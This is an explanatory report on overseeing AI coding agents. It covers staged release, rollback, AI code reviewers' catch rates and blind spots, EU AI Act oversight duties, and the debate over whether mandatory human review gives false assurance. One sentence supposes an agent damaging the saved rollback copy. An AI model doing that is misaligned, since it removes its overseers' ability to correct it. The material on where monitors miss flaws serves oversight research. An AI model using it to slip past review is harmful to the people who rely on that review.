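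In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and watches for problems before releasing it more widely. This limits the damage from faults that ordinary use exposes. It is much less effective against security flaws, which may cause no problems until an attacker finds them, and releasing a security patch slowly leaves most users on the vulnerable version for longer. The company can at least patch the systems most at risk first. In Tuskira's illustration, a flaw in the web server nginx seems to threaten 1,200 of a company's servers, but only three are publicly reachable, use the vulnerable feature and lack other protection, so those three get the patch immediately.

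Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, so reviewers can let more actions through and correct mistakes afterwards. It works only if the agent can't damage the saved copy and someone notices the mistake while that copy still exists. It can't recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again.

A second model can read everything. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that people had confirmed. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, counting only its five most important comments on each change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Opus 5 also identified 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed and people found only after the change was accepted.

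The agents scored up to 25.5 percentage points lower on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. They also had more trouble with large changes and sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did. The main score doesn't count false alarms, which take people's time. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI-generated reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems, but didn't help them find more serious problems or save time.

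An AI reviewer can also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a solver (a program that settles logical questions) had proved vulnerable. They recognised 70 as vulnerable and passed the other 19.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes ordinary software would not usually count as high-risk.

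Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

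The Act requires oversight to match a system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote identification from biometric data such as faces, where two qualified people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

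### Does mandatory review give false assurance?

Critics argue that a required approval can be worse than none. If everyone expects a person to catch mistakes, the developer may test less and the organisation may give the agent more access. The reviewer then takes the blame for errors that nobody could have found in the time allowed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can develop long before any visible failure. The problem may also worsen over time, because a developer who only approves code may lose the ability to judge it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research showing that unused skills fade, and that skills that require thinking and accuracy fade faster than physical ones.

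Defenders of review reply that these faults come from badly organised review, and that some remedies don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. *Trusting the Tool* lists several methods that reduce over-reliance, including having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's. Careful reading also finds what machines miss, as Team Atlanta's manual check of patches showed.

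The critics have the stronger case when people must approve every action, because measured catch rates are very low and fall as the requests continue. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The critics' case is much weaker when experts have enough time to examine a plan or a finished patch, since the experiments least favourable to human review did not test either situation. The evidence also does not establish how many flawed patches a project's own maintainers catch in their normal work.

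An organisation can measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch by planting known errors in the agent's output. If they catch 14 of 20, their estimated catch rate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, especially those that pass the tests, or the organisation will overestimate how much its reviewers catch.
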